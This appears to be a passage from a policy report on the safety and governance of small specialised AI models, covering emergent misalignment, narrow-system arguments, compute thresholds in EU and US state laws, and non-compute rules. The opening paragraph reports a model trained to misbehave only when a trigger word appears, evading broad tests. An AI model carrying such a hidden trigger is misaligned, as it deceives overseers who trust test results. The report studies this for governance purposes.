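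These results may overstate the risk for a hospital or a manufacturer, whose training examples would mostly be correct. In OpenAI's tests, a small share of wrong answers did not cause the effect. The models tested are also at least a generation old. But a firm that tests its model only on its own tasks would not notice misbehaviour on others. Even broad tests can miss the problem. Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt.

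### The case that narrow systems are safer

K. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for narrow systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which introduced the idea of Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that developers can get the benefits of very advanced AI from many systems that each provide a limited service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each service has a defined task, limited resources and an end point, and none needs long-term goals. People can test each service against its task, and use some services to check others.

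The usual objection to narrow systems is that customers want an agent that handles a whole project, and the popularity of general agents suggests that they do. This affects which systems people will build, but it doesn't settle whether narrow ones are safer.

Some specialised models clearly pose little risk of misuse or deception. The 0.1-billion-parameter model that sorts a hospital's online requests can only choose from a list of categories. Its owner can measure how often it gets each category wrong, and however it was trained, it can't explain a weapon or deceive anyone in conversation. The same is true of a model that recognises diseased cassava leaves, and of many biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools that help with biological design and experiments, and sets aside many that only classify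 or interpret data.

Narrow models can also make other models safer. Rathi and Radford trained a 224-million-parameter classifier for their filter, and it was better at spotting medical words than a general one with 395 million parameters.

The argument fails where the narrow task is dangerous. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, and Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that they may pose greater risks than chatbots. Testing can confirm that a tool accurately predicts how a virus mutates, but that accuracy is what makes the tool dangerous.

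It also doesn't fit most of the specialised models that people build. A fine-tuned language model has a specialised use but keeps most of its base model's general abilities. Emergent misalignment shows that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on all the others. The owner can recover some of the safety by restricting the output. A model like Bridgewater's that only has to decide whether an article is relevant can run inside software that accepts only "yes" or "no". A drafting assistant for doctors has to write freely, so its owner needs to test it much like a general model.

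Drexler's proposal also relies on combining services, and a combination can do things that none of its parts can. A protein tool that is harmless when used by someone who doesn't understand it may become harmful once an agent can run it for them. Anyone assessing a narrow model has to consider which other systems people will connect it to, and those connections can change long after the developer publishes it.

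## Laws and proposals for governing many small models

A law that applies only above a threshold of training compute does not cover most specialised models, because their builders use so little. The European Union, California and New York all have such thresholds, at 10²³, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed and price assumed earlier for a single accelerator, training runs of those sizes cost roughly $130,000, $13 million and $130 million, while the nine-hour run on 200 million tokens cost under $20.

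### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Further test | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ | The model generates text, speech, images or video | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ | None | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Most duties need revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Additional duties need revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

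The lower EU threshold helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning able to do a wide range of tasks. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The law firm BCLP, in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), compares the threshold to the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, such a model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. According to the news site PPC Land, the guidelines' examples are eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

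A small model can exceed the lower threshold, but only if it is trained on an enormous amount of text. BloombergGPT would exceed it, at 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. An eight-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 160 billion domain tokens would use less than a tenth of that amount.

Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can do as well as on its training compute. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model this narrow can therefore stay outside these rules at any size.

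The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also classify a general-purpose model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or its number of users.

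California's SB 53 covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Stricter duties apply to "large frontier developers", which the National Law Review defines as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and, according to Sidley's copy of the bill, send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

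Lawmakers dropped independent audits from the bill and raised its revenue threshold in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act was broader as first signed. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At the prices above, $5 million buys about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause would have covered models trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and that definition doesn't mention distillation. An amendment also replaced New York's compute-based test for a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from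 $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. However, a new state office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so the law may still change in practice.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, a requirement that California dropped.

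### The revoked threshold for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out small specialised models. It required companies to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Evo 2 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have been twenty times that threshold but is a fiftieth of the Californian one. It exceeds the EU's lower threshold, but it doesn't meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model because it generates DNA sequences instead of text, speech, images or video. None of the compute thresholds in the table therefore applies to Evo 2, one of the most capable biological models.

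The biological threshold was also crude, because it treated all biological sequence data alike. It would have required a report on a large model of plant genomes but not on a small model trained on virus mutations.

### The one-third rule, worked through

Most specialised models start from somebody else's base model, so it matters in the EU when the person who adapts it takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens once the adaptation uses one-third as much compute as training the original model did.

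Training a base model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A hospital group might then continue pretraining the model on 10 billion tokens of medical text.

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| One pass over 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% |
| Eight copies, four epochs each, averaged | 1.5 × 10²² | 2.1% |
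| One-third rule | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33% |

The hospital group would need to train one copy of the model on about five trillion tokens, or 500 passes over its text, to reach the last row. Even the third row, which reflects a generous use of compute to make up for missing data, is only a sixteenth of the amount required.

The original developer used between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model, so it must meet the basic duties of providing documentation, information for those who build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The first two don't apply if it publishes the model under a genuinely open licence. The hospital group has none of these duties. If it crossed the one-third threshold, its duties as a provider would cover only its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Neither party would have duties under the California and New York laws,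 because the base model used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the base model, it should use a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Thomson Reuters' pass over 200 billion tokens, one of the largest customisation projects described earlier, took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the later training on search tools. That is below even the smaller figure, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

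The European Commission intended this result, and writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This is sensible for paperwork, since a thousand clinics each documenting the same base model would produce little of use, but it makes less sense for risk. Training on six thousand examples of insecure code changed how a model behaved on unrelated questions, and a training run of that size uses about a 400,000th of the compute that the one-third rule would require for this base model.

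Legal duties also depend on who does the training. Orrick notes that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model for a speciality, the result remains part of the same model, and the provider's duties still apply to it. A customer who downloads the weights and does the same training has no such duties.

The guidelines treat a small European firm that has done no training as a model's provider in one case, when the base model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the firm builds the model into a product and sells it there. Because so many specialised models are built on Chinese and American bases, firms should check the developer's terms before they start.

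California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for fine-tuning. It would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That is nearly as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, so the bill would have missed ordinary fine-tuning as well.

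Using more compute to make up for limited data could push some specialised models trained from scratch over the lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The recipe that used the most compute in the experiments, an ensemble of five large models, would take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP on five billion tokens. That compute grows with the square of the dataset. If a regulator counted the ensemble as one model, it would therefore pass the lower threshold at about 5.5 billion tokens and the higher one, 10²⁵ FLOP, at about 55 billion. Few people with that much text would have a reason to train from scratch.

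### Is compute a good place to draw the line?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely by testing what they can do. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when it is still possible to take precautions. Outsiders can check the figure against the hardware used. Large runs are also expensive, so a threshold spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler don't want compute to determine which precautions a developer takes.

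Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones, and to methods that improve a model with little or no extra training compute, such as better data, distillation and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. She expects the fixed thresholds that governments have written to fail to reduce risk. She prefers thresholds that move as models change, combined with other indicators.

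Kaplan's disclosure of December 2026 is the best new evidence for Hooker's side. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. According to a passage quoted in a comment by backslashN, many of them used "considerably less". The comment also reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, guessed that the exceptions are the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5.

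Legislators set SB 53's frontier threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic counts compute as the law does, SB 53 doesn't require a release report for most of the Claude models released in the law's first year. The company can still qualify as a large frontier developer because of one bigger model, so its safety framework and other company-wide duties would remain. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold probably still covers most of the models, though "considerably less" could mean that some fall below it.

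The disclosure refutes Heim and Koessler only in part. Even a model that used half of 10²⁶ FLOP needed about 35 million accelerator-hours, so compute still separates these models from a hospital's model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company uses much of its compute on experiments that aren't counted in any single model's total, which is a reason to look at the company's overall computing as well as its largest training run.

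The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already raised a similar problem with SB 53. DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below the threshold, even though American government tests found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The law partly allows for this by requiring the California Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make.

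Several current proposals would lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. One is AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, which would also put outside evaluators inside the companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Another is a federal bill drafted by Anthropic. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In an earlier post, he predicted that the federal bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

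His comparison now looks too strong, because some frontier models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which put them within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. The worry about cost is better founded. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $13 million by the calculation above, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve.

Forecasts put the number of covered models in the hundreds at most. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) extrapolated from the growth of compute and expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, both 90% intervals. The second range may be too high if outsiders have overestimated the compute of Claude models. The lower EU threshold, 10²³ FLOP, already covers more models. In 2025, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 above it and another 126 that might be.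 Even 327 models would be fewer than one in 5,000 of those that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face that year.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models each year, which keeps a regulator's work manageable. But as the largest runs grew, models of a given ability would fall outside the rules without being any safer.

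Another option is to measure the model's performance directly. Pachocki proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that using loss as a limit has drawbacks. It would work poorly for specialised models, because loss on OpenAI's code doesn't measure what a model knows about virology and can't be calculated for a protein model.

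None of these adjustments solves the problem of small models. The insecure-code experiment used about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is half an hour's work for a single chip. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover an enormous number of harmless fine-tuning jobs. Anyone who wants to regulate dangerous small models has to identify them by something other than compute.

### Rules that don't rely on training compute

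| Rules on | Whom they reach | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers, by revenue or spending | The largest AI companies | Small firms, and individuals who publish models |
| Uses | Anyone who deploys a model for a sensitive purpose | People who conceal the use, and many research tools |
| Hosting and fine-tuning services | Public models, and customers who hand over training data | Models trained and kept on private machines |
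| Base-model providers | Flaws and knowledge that many derivatives inherit | Models trained from scratch, and flaws added later |
| Hazardous datasets | Anyone who needs the data, however little compute they have | Data already in circulation, and harm that needs no rare data |

Rules on developers suit dangers that come from a company's whole operation, such as AI systems that help build their successors. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), SB 27, introduced alongside AB 1, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 also includes compute in its test. Thomson Reuters takes in billions of dollars a year, but revenue alone doesn't make it a large frontier developer.

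A broader version is under discussion. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training and after release. Read literally, the standards would cover a three-person firm that fine-tunes Qwen. The bills that followed are much narrower, and Mowshowitz notes that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. No state has yet worked out what proportionate rules for small developers would require.

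Rules on uses fit ordinary specialised models best. The EU AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including sorting job applications, judging people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, check its data and allow for human oversight, whether the model has 0.1 billion parameters or a trillion. A hospital that buys a triage tool therefore gets some protection even though nobody involved is near a compute threshold. (In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties.)

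But regulators can't regulate a use they don't know about, and a person planning to misuse a biological model won't register it as a high-risk product. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could exclude many biological tools.

Hosting and fine-tuning services deal with far more models than any regulator could. Rules could require model hubs to record which model each upload was built from and to remove models that fail a test for a specific hazard, and could require fine-tuning services to screen training data and keep customer records. Existing frontier laws mostly do not regulate these companies. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed them on companies that rent out computing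 power.

Such rules would be most useful against careless or moderately determined people, because anyone can still train downloaded weights on a private machine. For confidential records, a check that runs automatically on a hospital's own computers might be a reasonable compromise, though a dishonest customer could tamper with it.

Rules on base-model providers would reach more models per company regulated. They could require a provider to filter hazardous text before training, test how the model behaves after typical fine-tuning, and tell users when it finds a flaw. The experiments on filtering suggest that its effects can survive a good deal of later training. But the heavier duties under the EU Act start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and many popular base models took less to train. Qwen3-235B, which Bridgewater adapted, uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens,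 so its training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has more influence on what specialised models can do than many larger models that can't be downloaded.

A test based on how many people build on a model would cover such cases. The Commission can already apply such a test in part, because it can consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to designate one below the threshold. But a provider learns that its model is popular only after publishing the weights, when it can no longer recall them. Strict rules might also persuade companies to stop publishing weights, which would reduce the risk from misuse but deprive hospitals and small manufacturers of the base models they depend on.

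Rules on hazardous datasets restrict access to an input that compute can't supply. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The higher levels would apply to a small amount of data that could teach a model dangerous skills, particularly measurements that link changes in a virus to traits such as how easily it spreads. Researchers would have to prove their identity and explain why they need such data, and at the highest levels they would work with it inside secure computing systems.

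A data rule fits the evidence on filtering better than a compute threshold does, because a filter protects a model only while the missing data is hard to get. It also applies equally to a laboratory with one accelerator and a company with a million.

Restricting data works poorly once the data has been published, because nobody can withdraw a virus genome from the thousands of computers that hold a copy. Deciding what to restrict is also difficult, because the measurements that would help an attacker can help people who design vaccines. Controls would probably do the most good if funders and laboratories agreed on them before running new experiments, so that they applied while the results were still in one place.
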